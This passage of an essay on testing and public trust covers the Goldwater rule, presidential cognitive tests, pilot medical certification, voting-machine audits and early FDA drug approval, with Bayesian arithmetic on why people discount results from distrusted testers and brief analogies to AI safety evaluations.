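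Critics of the rule doubt that an examination is as important as the APA assumes. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017), in *The Goldwater Rule*, concluded that the rule rests on "dubious scientific assumptions". They found that psychologists can often do without a direct examination if they have other good sources, such as interviews with family and friends (Emory University, 2017). The psychiatrist Leonard Glass told Scientific American that federal agencies have for decades asked psychiatrists to assess foreign leaders from a distance. Jerrold Post, who used to write such profiles for the CIA, published one of Saddam Hussein in 1990 because he feared that officials who misread Hussein would get people killed. He argued that a "duty to warn" can sometimes outweigh the rule.

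The APA also seems to enforce the rule unevenly. Scientific American's *Psychiatrists Call for Rollback of Policy* describes how former APA president Jeffrey Lieberman publicly defended the rule but also said Trump showed signs of incipient dementia, and apparently faced no sanction.

Lilienfeld and colleagues are probably right that a diagnosis from a distance can be accurate. That would not have helped much in 1964, because a Goldwater supporter had no way to tell a careful inference from a preference for Johnson expressed in medical terms. A Trump supporter has the same difficulty today with the physicians who declared Trump mentally unfit in May 2026 and called for his removal (MindSite News, *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office*, 2026).

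But the rule has a serious drawback. If a psychiatrist needs the president's permission both to examine him and to speak publicly about him, the public will hear mainly from doctors the president has chosen. Trump's physician, Captain Sean Barbabella, is a military officer, so his patient is also his commander-in-chief.

### How the demand changed sides

No American statute requires presidents to disclose their medical records, as Fortune (2026) noted, and none specifies which cognitive test a president takes, who gives it or what happens after a poor score. Each party has therefore been free to design a test for the other party's president.

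Democrats began the demands for testing in 2017, when Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced a resolution asking the vice president and the Cabinet to have Trump examined. In her press release, which BioEdge quoted, she raised the possibility of early-stage dementia. In January 2018 Trump asked his physician, Ronny Jackson, for a cognitive test. Jackson gave him the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) and reported a perfect score of 30, according to The Yeshiva World's *High Difficulty* (2026). In June 2021 Jackson, by then a Republican congressman, and 13 colleagues urged President Joe Biden to follow Trump's example and take a test.

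Trump himself preferred to demand drug tests. He proposed one before a debate with Hillary Clinton in 2016, and in both 2020 and 2024 he demanded that Biden take one and offered to take one too. He therefore nominally accepted the same test for his own side, but he did not say which drugs the laboratory should look for or what should follow from a positive result. No candidate is known to have taken a test. Trump also argued in 2020 that only drugs could explain why Biden had debated better than before. By that reasoning, a strong performance would count against Biden as evidence of drug use, just as a weak one would count as evidence of decline.

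Nikki Haley made a more even-handed proposal when she launched her campaign for the Republican nomination in February 2023. She called for mandatory mental competency tests for politicians over 75. The rule would have applied to her two main rivals, Biden, who was 80, and Trump, who was 76, but not to Haley, who was 51. She did not specify a test or a penalty for failing it in her launch speech.

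Biden never published a cognitive test score as president, and said in July 2024 that he took a cognitive test every day by doing the job. By then his party was turning against him because of his televised debate with Trump on 27 June, in which he repeatedly lost his thread. He left the race 24 days after the debate. Although the debate was not a medical test and could not show why Biden had struggled, both campaigns had accepted its rules and everyone saw all of it at the same time.

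House Republicans kept investigating after Biden left office. James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee, subpoenaed Biden's physician, Kevin O'Connor. O'Connor declined to answer questions, citing medical confidentiality and his constitutional right against self-incrimination.

In April 2026 the party demanding a test changed again. After Trump threatened on social media that "a whole civilization will die tonight" in Iran, Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Barbabella to demand a comprehensive neuropsychological assessment of Trump, with published results and a briefing under oath. He quoted Comer's statements about Biden and said he trusted that Comer would "stand by this important principle". A White House spokesman replied that Raskin was "a stupid person's idea of a smart person" and that Democrats like him had covered up Biden's decline,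 according to Axios' *Raskin demands Trump cognitive test in 25th Amendment push* (2026).

After Trump's physical examination on 26 May, Barbabella reported a score of 30 out of 30 on the MoCA and concluded that the president was "fully fit" for all his duties (Miami Herald, 2026). On 18 June Raskin (2026) repeated his demand and asked why a man in excellent health had needed 22 specialists. His demand was consistent with his April letter, in which he had asked for a full assessment as well as a screening test, and Barbabella had announced only a screening score. But Raskin did not state in either letter what result would satisfy him.

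By then Trump was also calling for compulsory tests, writing on 31 May that everyone running for president or vice president should have to take "high difficulty" cognitive tests and that Congress should demand it. The president and one of his leading critics both wanted more testing but still hadn't agreed on which test to use.

They do not share a record of past tests. Trump claimed four perfect scores in May, but in a July post quoted by Shepparton News he said he had requested the test three times and aced it each time. Outsiders cannot easily check, partly because the White House's October 2025 health report did not mention whether he had taken one, as The Daily Beast's *White House Hides Truth on Trump's Health After MRI Bombshell* pointed out. In November, St badhon's (2026) Substack post *Seven Months of Unanswered Letters About the President's Health* reported that the White House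 had still not answered the requests and that the people making them would gain subpoena power on 3 January. A subpoena cannot make a president sit a test, and although it can bring a doctor to a hearing, it cannot make him talk, as Comer found.

Voters are less divided than the politicians, at least about general rules. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 82% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats favoured a maximum age for elected officials in Washington. *How much should voters know about lawmakers' health?* (Bullis, 2026) cites a 2025 Ipsos poll in which most Americans said the public gets too little information about lawmakers' health. Voters divide more along party lines when a pollster names a politician. In an August 2023 AP-NORC poll, 89% of Republicans thought Biden was too old to be effective for another term, as did 69% of Democrats, even though he was their own party's president.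 Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to think the same of Trump.

### What a score of 30 means

The MoCA takes about ten minutes. The patient recalls a list of words, repeats numbers forwards and backwards, repeatedly subtracts the same number starting from 100, compares pairs of objects and gives the time and place. Doctors treat a score of 26 or more out of 30 as normal, and a lower score as a reason for further testing. Trump described his score of 30 as a sign of "extreme intelligence", but the neurologist who created the test, Ziad Nasreddine, told Jacobson that it can only reassure people that their cognitive functions are normal (*Cognitive test Trump took screens for signs of dementia, not intelligence levels*, 2026).

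Nasreddine and colleagues (2005) tried the test on 94 people with mild cognitive impairment, 93 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 90 healthy older people. With the cut-off at 26, 90% of the people with mild cognitive impairment failed (the test's *sensitivity*) and 87% of the healthy people passed (its *specificity*).

These numbers sound better than they are. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them, or 10%, are impaired. Ninety of those 100 will fail. But 13% of the 900 healthy people will fail too, which adds another 117. So only 90 of the 207 people who fail, or about 43%, are impaired:

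0.90 × 0.10 / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.13 × 0.90) ≈ 0.43

A pass is more informative. Of the 793 people who pass, only 10 are impaired, which is about 1.3%. (Tests for dangerous AI capabilities work the other way round.)

The 10% is an assumption, and political opponents are unlikely to share it. The table applies the same arithmetic to people who start with different beliefs about a president.

| Chance of impairment, before the test | After a fail | After a pass |
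|---|---|---|
| 2% (a loyal supporter) | 12% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 43% | 1.3% |
| 50% (a convinced opponent) | 87% | 10% |

A failed test leaves the two partisans further apart, even though both have reasoned correctly. The supporter can still say the president is probably fine, while the opponent is now nearly sure he isn't. A pass brings them closer together, but only if the opponent trusts the doctor who reports it.

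The opponent also has reasonable grounds to discount a pass. The 2005 study compared patients who already had a diagnosis with healthy volunteers, and nobody knows the error rates for presidents. A very able person can lose considerable ability and still score 26. Someone who has taken the test several times may also score higher because of practice. Jonathan Reiner, who was Dick Cheney's cardiologist, questioned why Trump's doctors had given him the test a fourth time.

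Even a perfectly accurate MoCA would not show whether a president is fit for office. *What Trump's Physical Exam Doesn't Test*, a commentary on the May report by the physician Gounder, argues that fitness for office depends on how someone functions, including how sound their judgement is. The MoCA doesn't test whether someone can weigh conflicting advice at three in the morning or tell when an adviser is lying. A reckless president could score a perfect 30, while one with a mildly failing memory could score 24 and still govern well with notes and a good staff.

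This is a problem for Raskin as well as for Barbabella. Most of the behaviour described in Raskin's April letter is threats, profanity and a speech about the war to children at an Easter party. A full neuropsychological assessment takes hours and measures much more than the MoCA, but a normal result would not make the threats less alarming to people who were alarmed by them. Barbabella also had other medical findings, but "fully fit to carry out all duties" is a much stronger claim than a normal memory test and healthy organs can support.

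### Pilots have rules

Wilbert Lyons, a former Air Force flight surgeon, was one of the psychiatrists who defended Goldwater in *Fact*. He wrote that Goldwater, who still held a commission in the Air Force Reserve, "could not be a jet pilot if he were emotionally unstable". Lyons was appealing to a testing regime that existed before anyone had a reason to question Goldwater's stability.

Civil aviation also has a test with agreed rules. An American airline captain must hold a first-class medical certificate, which lasts a year for pilots under 40 and six months for older ones. Federal rules list the standards, including the sharpness of vision required in each eye, and name disqualifying conditions such as psychosis, bipolar disorder and epilepsy. A doctor approved by the Federal Aviation Administration carries out the examination. A pilot who fails can apply for a special certificate or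 appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, but cannot fly passengers in the meantime. Passengers never see the results and seldom ask for them, because an airline pilot cannot fly without a certificate.

The system has well-known faults. William Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots, and more than half said they had avoided medical care for fear of losing their certificates. The system is weakest on cognition, because airline pilots do not take a routine cognitive test. Congress relies instead on a retirement age, which it set at 65 in 2007. Fixed rules stop an airline, a union or a passenger from changing the pass mark after seeing who failed, but they do not guarantee that a test measures the right thing or that people answer honestly.

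Testing pilots is also easier than testing presidents, because no party gains power when a doctor grounds a pilot, whereas removing a president undoes the result of an election.

### What would settle it

Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet can declare a president unable to do the job. Congress may create another body to take the Cabinet's place, but it never has. A week after his April letter, Raskin reintroduced a bill to create one, with 50 House Democrats as original cosponsors. According to his office, both parties' leaders in each chamber would choose 16 members from among retired senior officials, physicians and psychiatrists, and those 16 would choose a chair. Serving politicians, federal employees and military officers could not sit on it. Congress could order the commission to examine a president, but removing him would still require the vice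 president's agreement.

The bill handles the choice of testers well. Its ban on federal employees and officers is an improvement on using a military doctor who serves under the president. It does less to settle the criterion. The commission would have to decide what the amendment's phrase "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office" means while judging a particular president. Raskin also introduced versions of the bill in 2017 and 2020, when Trump was president too, and he argued for this one by listing Trump's recent behaviour, so Republicans can hardly miss that he has Trump in mind.

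The parties would find it easier to agree on rules that first applied to whoever takes office after the next presidential election, because neither would know whose president the rules would hurt. Congress could then name the tests in advance, take a baseline score from each new president and have a panel chosen by both parties publish later scores on fixed dates. Since more than half of the people who fail a screening test may be healthy, a low score should lead only to a full examination. Congress probably could not make passing a condition of office without amending the Constitution, but candidates could agree to take the tests, as they already agree to the rules of debates.

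A test with agreed rules would settle only whether a president's memory and reasoning had declined. Whether he is fit to govern would remain a political judgement. The 25th Amendment treats it as one, because a president who disputes the finding gets his powers back unless two-thirds of both chambers of Congress vote against him. But the narrower question is still worth settling. When people demand a test without first agreeing on what counts as failing and what would follow, a president can cite a perfect score as proof of genius, his opponents can ask for a longer test, and no rule excludes either response. Amodei's standard of "unacceptable" risk could lead to the same dispute unless Congress or a regulator defined the word before the first model was tested.

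## Does a clean result persuade those who demanded the test? Voting machines and ballot audits

American voting machines are tested under rules written in advance. Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in 2002, after Florida's punch-card ballots had left the 2000 presidential election in doubt for five weeks. The act gave states money for new machines and created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). Neither party is meant to hold more than two of the EAC's four seats, and the commission needs three votes to act, so neither party can act alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026), Congress designed the EAC to assist the states and gave it very little power to regulate them.

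A manufacturer pays an EAC-accredited laboratory to test its machine against voluntary federal guidelines. If the machine passes, the EAC certifies it. Each state then decides whether to require that certificate, whether to add its own tests and which machines to approve. IRG (2026), a briefing from the Institute for Responsive Government, points out that the federal government cannot make a state remove or alter a machine. After an election, most states also check some of the paper ballots against the machine count. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) notes that states differ on who orders a recount, how many ballots to check and who pays.

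These procedures have produced many clean results. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, compiled audits that the states had never collected in one place. But many people whose candidate lost have continued to doubt the machines, and they have not all come from one party.

### Democrats and Diebold

In 2003 the source code of a touchscreen voting machine appeared on the internet. The machine was made by Diebold, whose voting systems were used in 37 states. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues read the code and reported in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004) that a voter could program a smartcard at home and use it to vote repeatedly without the machine's software detecting it. A poll worker could change votes or work out who had cast them. The machines also sent their results without verifying that the receiving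 computer was the central server.

The machine kept no paper record, so the election depended on its software. Kohno and colleagues wanted it to print a ballot that the voter could read and officials would keep as the main record of the vote. If the software miscounted, officials could count the paper ballots.

Diebold's machine had been certified, but nobody had published the analysis behind the certificate. Maryland and Ohio then hired three firms to examine the machines independently. All three supported the findings, and one used doctored smartcards to vote more than once in a mock election. The criticism was technically sound and came out more than a year before the 2004 election.

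Diebold's chief executive, Walden O'Dell, had told Ohio Republicans in a fundraising letter that he was committed to helping the state deliver its electoral votes to George W. Bush. When Bush won Ohio, and with it the presidency, some Democrats connected the letter with the flaws. Eight days after the election, a computer scientist summarised the Kohno paper on Daily Kos (2004), a Democratic-leaning site, for readers worried about "the potential for e-voting fraud". In January 2005, 31 House Democrats and one senator voted to reject Ohio's electoral votes, mostly citing long queues and other irregularities.

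Kohno and colleagues had shown that somebody could steal votes on a Diebold machine. They had no evidence that anybody had done so, and most Ohioans had voted on punch cards that year anyway. But where people did vote on paperless machines, nobody could prove the count was right, because there were no paper ballots to recount.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper ballots alone do not settle a dispute, because someone has to decide how many to check. A traditional audit checks a fixed share, often around 1%, however close the race. A risk-limiting audit draws ballots at random until the sample meets a preset statistical standard or officials have counted every ballot by hand. *Here’s how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026) explained both kinds to voters on the morning of the 2026 midterms.

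Suppose the machines report that one candidate won by 55% to 45%. Officials choose a risk limit of 5%, which means that if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming the mistake. One common method then works as follows:

1. Start with the number 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. Multiply the number by 1.1 if the ballot is for the reported winner and by 0.9 if it is for the loser. (These are the reported shares divided by one half.)
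3. Stop and confirm the result once the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05.
4. If officials give up before it gets there, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the race.

If the race was really a tie, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1, so the number has no tendency to grow. A number that starts at 1 and behaves this way has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is smaller still. But if the reported result is right, the logarithm of the number grows by about 0.005 per ballot, and the audit takes about 600 ballots on average:

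ln 20 / (0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9) ≈ 600

The number of ballots an audit must sample depends on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. Auditing a 55–45 race takes about 600 ballots in a city or a large state, while auditing a 51–49 race takes about 15,000.

Officials fix the stopping rule before they draw the first ballot. If they could lower the threshold from 20 to 5 after a slow start, they might be accepting a one-in-five chance of confirming the wrong winner. A losing candidate who demands another thousand ballots after the number has reached 20 has no statistical case, because the 5% limit already covers every point at which the audit could have stopped. An unlucky draw does little harm, since the audit continues, at worst to a full hand count. AI safety evaluations have no equivalent of a full hand count, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

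The audit checks only whether the machine count gave the right winner for the ballots in the boxes. It cannot show that eligible voters cast those ballots or that nobody added any.

### Republicans and Dominion

In 2010 Dominion bought much of Diebold's old voting business. After the 2020 election, Trump and his allies claimed that Dominion's machines had switched votes to Joe Biden, and many Republicans blamed the company for Trump's defeat. Fox News, which broadcast versions of the claim, paid Dominion $787.5 million in 2023 to settle a libel suit.

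Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, found serious security flaws in the Dominion voting machine that Georgia used. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed them in 2022 but said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. So Republicans, much like Democrats in 2004, had good evidence that an attack was possible and none that one had happened.

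They also had paper ballots, which many Democrats in 2004 had lacked. Georgia voted on paperless Diebold machines from 2002 until 2019, when a federal judge ordered the state to stop using them after that year. Its new Dominion machines printed ballots. Biden led there by roughly 14,000 votes out of five million, so a risk-limiting audit might have needed a sample of about a million ballots. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican secretary of state, therefore had the counties count every ballot by hand.

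The hand count confirmed that Biden had won. It also turned up several thousand ballots that four counties had failed to scan or upload, which cut his lead by more than a thousand votes. Finding mistakes in the loser's favour ought to make an audit more believable, but Trump called it a "fake recount" because officials were not checking signatures on the envelopes of postal ballots. He asked for a machine recount, which Biden won by 11,779 votes. State investigators then checked the signatures on about 15,000 envelopes in Cobb County and found no fraudulent ballots. Four days after they announced this, Trump telephoned Raffensperger and said he wanted to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin.

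By then only a test that produced a different winner could have satisfied Trump. The count was still worth doing. Raffensperger, who had voted for Trump, certified Biden's victory, and the courts rejected the challenges. A clean result can settle who takes office without persuading the loser, as long as the law sets the consequences of that result in advance.

### The Maricopa review

Two audits in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, had found no significant errors when Republican state senators asked for a third. The county refused. According to Courthouse News, the Senate then hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida cybersecurity firm that had never audited an election. Its chief executive, Doug Logan, had links to Lin Wood, a lawyer who promoted conspiracy theories about the election. Law&Crime's *Pro-Trump Arizona 'Forensic Audit' Draft Results Confirm President Biden's Win* put the cost at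 $5.7 million and reported that Trump loyalists and Arizona taxpayers had each paid part of it.

Counters tallied two races as the ballots passed them on a rotating stand. Other workers photographed the ballots and examined them under ultraviolet light, and some looked for bamboo fibres because of a rumour that someone had flown in fake ballots from Asia. The review differed from Georgia's count in most of the design choices that make up a testing regime.

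| Setting | Georgia hand count, 2020 | Maricopa review, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | County election workers, with observers from both parties | A firm that one party's senators chose |
| Payment | Public money | Trump supporters and taxpayers |
| Criterion | Which candidate had more votes on paper | A recount and an open-ended search for irregularities |
| Publication | Results for each county | A report to the Senate, with many of the records released later |
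| Consequence | State certification | None in law |

In September 2021 Cyber Ninjas reported 1,040,873 votes for Biden, 99 more than the official count, and 995,404 for Trump, 261 fewer. Karen Fann, the Republican president of the state Senate, accepted the numbers. "Truth is truth, numbers are numbers", she said in Good Morning America's *GOP-led review of Arizona ballots reaffirms Biden's win*, adding that the review had never been about overturning the election. The conservative Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From Findings of Arizona Election Audit* listed Biden's victory first.

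Others took the review as proof of fraud. Logan and two other witnesses had read the senators a long list of suspected irregularities, though they repeatedly acknowledged there could be innocent explanations. The next day Trump told a rally in Georgia that he had won the Arizona review "at a level that you wouldn't believe". Maricopa officials later checked the ballots the review had questioned and found fewer than 100 with a possible problem, out of 2.1 million cast.

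Biden's supporters had little reason to celebrate the count either. Three election analysts who studied Cyber Ninjas' records concluded that nobody could validate or replicate the count and that the firm had "proven absolutely nothing", according to an account on Election Law Blog. They accused the firm of making up its numbers. They deserve credit for criticizing a count whose result agreed with the official one.

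In August 2023, nearly two years after the review, a CNN poll found that 69% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters still thought Biden's win was not legitimate. The Arizona and Georgia counts did not end the dispute, though the poll cannot show what these voters would have thought without the counts.

### The arithmetic of distrust

Someone who distrusts the tester can reasonably dismiss a clean result. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a voting system is unsafe, and a tester uses a test that is right 90% of the time for both safe and unsafe systems. A pass should lower the observer's estimate to 10%, by the same arithmetic as for the presidents' cognitive tests.

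Now suppose the observer also sees an 80% chance that this tester always says "pass". An unsafe system would then pass with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a safe one with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Since either would probably pass, the result carries little information:

(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.46

The observer's belief has moved from 50% to 46%. A much better test hardly helps:

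| Chance that the tester always says "pass" | Belief that the system is unsafe, after a pass on a 90% accurate test | After a pass on a 99% accurate test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 50% | 37% | 34% |
| 80% | 46% | 45% |

For someone in the bottom row, cutting the test's error rate by nine-tenths is worth about one percentage point. Making the tester more credible, so that the chance of a rigged result falls from 80% to 50%, is worth about nine. AI developers and government offices that want the public to believe their evaluations could therefore gain more from changing who runs them, or from letting outsiders repeat them, than from improving the tests themselves. (Better tests are still worth having, because they find more dangers.)

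The pass also damages the tester's reputation. An honest tester would pass this system only half the time, while a rigged one always would, so the probability the observer assigns to the tester being rigged rises from 80% to 89%. A second pass from the same tester barely changes the observer's belief about the system.

A tester who always says "pass" would never report a failure. If this distrusted tester fails the system, the observer should therefore believe the result as fully as if the tester were known to be honest, and the belief that the system is unsafe rises to 90%. More generally, a result should persuade people most when it goes against what they expect the tester to say. Cyber Ninjas' finding for Biden looked so persuasive for this reason, and it might have been strong evidence if the count had been competent.

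As with the cognitive tests, the starting belief also matters. Someone who begins 95% sure that a system is unsafe will still be 68% sure after it passes the 90% accurate test, even if they trust the tester completely. To be persuaded, they would need several clean results from testers they trusted.

But asking for test after test has its own problem. Suppose a safe system undergoes ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is

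1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. With twenty tests it is 64%. An accuser who can keep demanding tests, and who needs only one alarm, will therefore often get one from a perfectly good system. Logan's list of irregularities worked in much this way, because each new comparison of voter records was another chance to find something odd.

One alarm in ten tests is weak grounds for an accusation. If each test would catch an unsafe system 90% of the time, an unsafe system should set off about nine alarms, so one alarm and nine passes is strong evidence that the system is safe. Both sides could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand how many tests to run and how to combine the results. A risk-limiting audit does this for ballots, because its risk limit applies to the whole sequence of draws.

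### What experiments show about audits and trust

In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, political scientists Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) ran survey experiments on 2,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov to test whether audits reassure people. In one experiment, everybody read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. One group read nothing more, while the others also read that audits had not changed the outcome. Two of those groups read as well that one state had found a difference in its total, of 0.02% in one group's version and 1% in the other's.

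Hearing only that an audit was clean made no measurable difference to people's confidence in the election. People who were also told the size of the error were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, and the effect was about the same whether the error was 1% or 0.02%. None of the three messages significantly raised confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

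In the second experiment, respondents saw pairs of imaginary counties and chose the one whose election result they trusted more. The researchers randomly varied six features, including who conducted the audit, how many ballots it covered and how many discrepancies it found. Posting the results publicly raised confidence most, and withholding them lowered it most. People also preferred audits of 10% of the ballots to audits of 1%. The number of discrepancies (0, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect. The abstract of *Trust in the Count*, a later version by Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues, repeats the main conclusion that how officials conduct an audit influences voters more than what it finds.

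Republicans and independents strongly preferred that an outside contractor do the audit, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to the partisan reviews in Arizona and Wisconsin, where one side had chosen the contractor. Respondents in both parties trusted a result more if their own party had won. But Democrats and Republicans reacted to most features of an audit in similar ways, even though most Democrats thought that officials miscounted fewer than 1% of ballots and only 13% of Republicans agreed.

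These results are encouraging for anyone designing a testing regime, but the counties were imaginary. Nobody's candidate had just lost, and no politician was telling respondents that the audit was a sham. *Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* reports a national survey experiment, conducted after the 2018 midterms, in which reading politicians' claims of fraud lowered people's confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore that confidence.

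Election officials may be more persuasive. Researchers worked with officials from Los Angeles County, Colorado, Georgia and Texas to show short messages to nearly 8,500 Americans after the 2022 midterms. One 30-second message raised trust by about a fifth of the initial gap between Democrats and Republicans. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports an experiment in which some people saw a graphic about a real local audit and others saw one about recycling. The audit graphics raised confidence in local elections, though apparently not in elections elsewhere. A clean audit in Phoenix may therefore do little to persuade someone in Ohio who thinks Arizona's election was stolen.

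Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, describe a Florida project that goes beyond summaries by posting ballot images online with the audit results, after processing the images to protect voters' privacy. Someone who distrusts both the county and its auditor can then inspect the images. By the arithmetic above, that matters more than another pass from the same tester.

### Federal officials join the dispute

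In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration turned the doubts about voting machines into official policy. In March 2025, Trump ordered the EAC to amend its guidelines so that machines would produce a paper record voters could check and would mostly stop counting votes from barcodes, which voters cannot read. Computer scientists had wanted similar changes for years. The same order directed the commission to require documentary proof of citizenship on the federal voter registration form. Most Democrats opposed that requirement, and opponents challenged it in court.

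The administration also ordered its own tests. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence commissioned two studies, according to *White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near* (Banco, Stewart and Landay, 2026). A contractor, Mojave Research, examined machines seized from Puerto Rico and found software weaknesses that it thought needed emergency repairs, but no evidence that anyone had hacked the machines. The intelligence office's own report also described serious vulnerabilities and did not conclude that anyone had used them to flip votes.

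By 19 June 2026 the White House had published neither study. Some officials feared that the intelligence office's report would make voters, particularly Republicans, less confident. Others thought it did too little to support Trump's claims about 2020. Nobody had set the terms of publication beforehand, so officials could weigh a finding's political effects before deciding whether the public should see it. The delay left people who had wanted to repair the machines before the midterms with months less time to do so.

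The EAC lost its last three members on 9 July, when the White House dismissed two and allowed the third to resign. The fourth commissioner, Donald Palmer, had resigned in April. The White House said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections, and cited a June Supreme Court ruling that had widened his power to do so. The Senate had confirmed all four commissioners without opposition, and leaders of both parties had recommended them. The three-vote requirement, which keeps one party from controlling the commission, does not prevent a president from removing all its members.

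Routine testing continued. The Election Assistance Commission's *Commission Operations in the Absence of Commissioners* (2026) lists the certification programme among the work staff may continue under existing delegations. Five systems were being tested against the newest guidelines at the end of 2025, according to the commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). But as Just Security explains, staff cannot adopt new guidelines or hear a manufacturer's appeal against losing its certificate. After Trump removed the commissioners, nobody was left who could adopt the guidelines he had ordered.

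A week later Trump gave a televised speech, *Address to the Nation on Election Security* (2026), in which he called the machines "easily compromised" and released declassified documents. He was right that intelligence agencies had long known of weaknesses. Michigan Public's *In primetime speech, Trump doesn't provide evidence for illegal voting* (2026) reports that Geoff Hale of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed the flaws were "real and worth fixing", but distinguished between flaws existing and someone exploiting them. Free Speech For People (2026), an advocacy group that has long warned about insecure machines, found plenty of evidence of poor security in the documents but no evidence of vote manipulation.

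Trump added that Venezuela's government had developed ways to alter vote totals that "could not be detected, even with an audit". If that were true of American machines, no clean audit would be evidence of an honest election. But software cannot rewrite a paper ballot that a voter has already checked, so a careful hand count would catch altered totals unless somebody had also tampered with the paper. That is a separate accusation and would need its own evidence.

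The administration offered to help fix the machines, but on 17 July the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, also warned state officials that they could lose funding or face investigations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Mullin pushes states to comply with election demands*, 2026). Tuquero (2026), in *Fact-checking Mullin’s claim that foreign adversaries can access voting machines*, found that large-scale attacks would be difficult and that there was no evidence that foreign adversaries had attempted them. In August CISA, part of Mullin's department, briefed state officials on security. According to PBS News' *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*, one official asked why they should trust an agency whose boss wanted to jail them, and another compared the briefing to "security theater". Officials who suspect that an agency wants to punish them have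 a reason to withhold the information it needs to find real flaws.

### The midterms

Distrust had by then spread well beyond Republicans. Stewart (2022) found that Americans were, on the usual measures, more confident in the election machinery after 2020 than after 2016, but much more divided by party. That division largely disappeared after Trump's victory in 2024. AP-NORC's *Most are confident votes were counted accurately in the 2024 presidential election* (2025) found that about six in ten of both Democrats and Republicans trusted the national count. In a survey of 11,406 eligible voters, the Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections found that confidence in the national count had dropped from 77% after the 2024 election to 60% ahead of the midterms, with double-digit falls among Democrats, Republicans and independents (*Surveying Public Trust in American Elections*). The states had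 not replaced their machines and audits after 2020 on a scale close to these swings in opinion, so the quality of the tests is unlikely to explain them.

The audits also gained new critics. The day before the midterms, Griffiths (2026) wrote in *Auditing the Audits* for the Election Truth Alliance that checks on the 2024 count in the swing states, all of which Trump had won, fell short of professional standards. Griffiths complained that the officials who run an election usually also vouch for it, and that elections have no equivalent of the board that oversees company auditors. This is a reasonable argument for outside auditors, but it is not evidence of a wrong count, just as the flaws in Diebold's code were not evidence of one in 2004.

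Some activists wanted Trump to go further. Cleta Mitchell, a lawyer who had joined his January 2021 call to Raffensperger, wrote in October that "lots of people" were asking Trump to declare a national emergency over electronic voting. In *Trump Declared a National Election Emergency Years Ago*, Mitchell (2026) argued that he had already declared one and asked why Washington had not acted on it. Later that month, Dolly Parton's sister claimed that a machine had switched her vote, but officials found no evidence of it (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*).

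Election Day, 3 November, brought few major problems, according to Huseman's *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (2026). False accusations still spread online within hours. PBS News' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) found no verified case of malfeasance before the polls closed.

Voting machines malfunctioned in New York's 17th congressional district, where the Republican Mike Lawler was defending his seat. In *Here's the Latest on the Voting Machine Fiasco*, written for the conservative site Townhall, Vespa (2026) described efforts by both parties to make sure every vote counted. New York had prepared for such failures long before anyone knew whose district they would affect. Its voters mark paper ballots, which officials can count when a scanner breaks, and its constitution gives the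 two main parties equal representation on the boards that run elections.

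## Do legal standards hold against political pressure? Drug and vaccine approval

American drug law lets a political appointee decide what a drug's trials show. Congress gave the health secretary the power to approve drugs. The secretary delegates it to the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who delegates most decisions to career scientists. The president picks both the secretary and the commissioner, and either can take a decision back from the scientists.

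### What protects a drug approval

Until 1962 a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, objected to a sedative called thalidomide, and she kept objecting for more than a year while the company complained to her superiors. She said what evidence was missing, including evidence about nerve damage and the effect on a fetus, though to the company her requests must have looked like an endless call for one more study. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children.

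Congress responded in 1962 with a law that requires a company to show that its drug is effective as well as safe. The company needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, so testimonials and a doctor's impressions do not count. A controlled trial compares people who take the drug with similar people who don't, preferably by assigning them at random.

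For decades the FDA usually asked for two such trials. Trials are conventionally designed so that a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking effective, which makes its chance in two independent trials 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. Since 1997 the law has also let the FDA accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. The FDA applied the new standard to older drugs too, whoever made them, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

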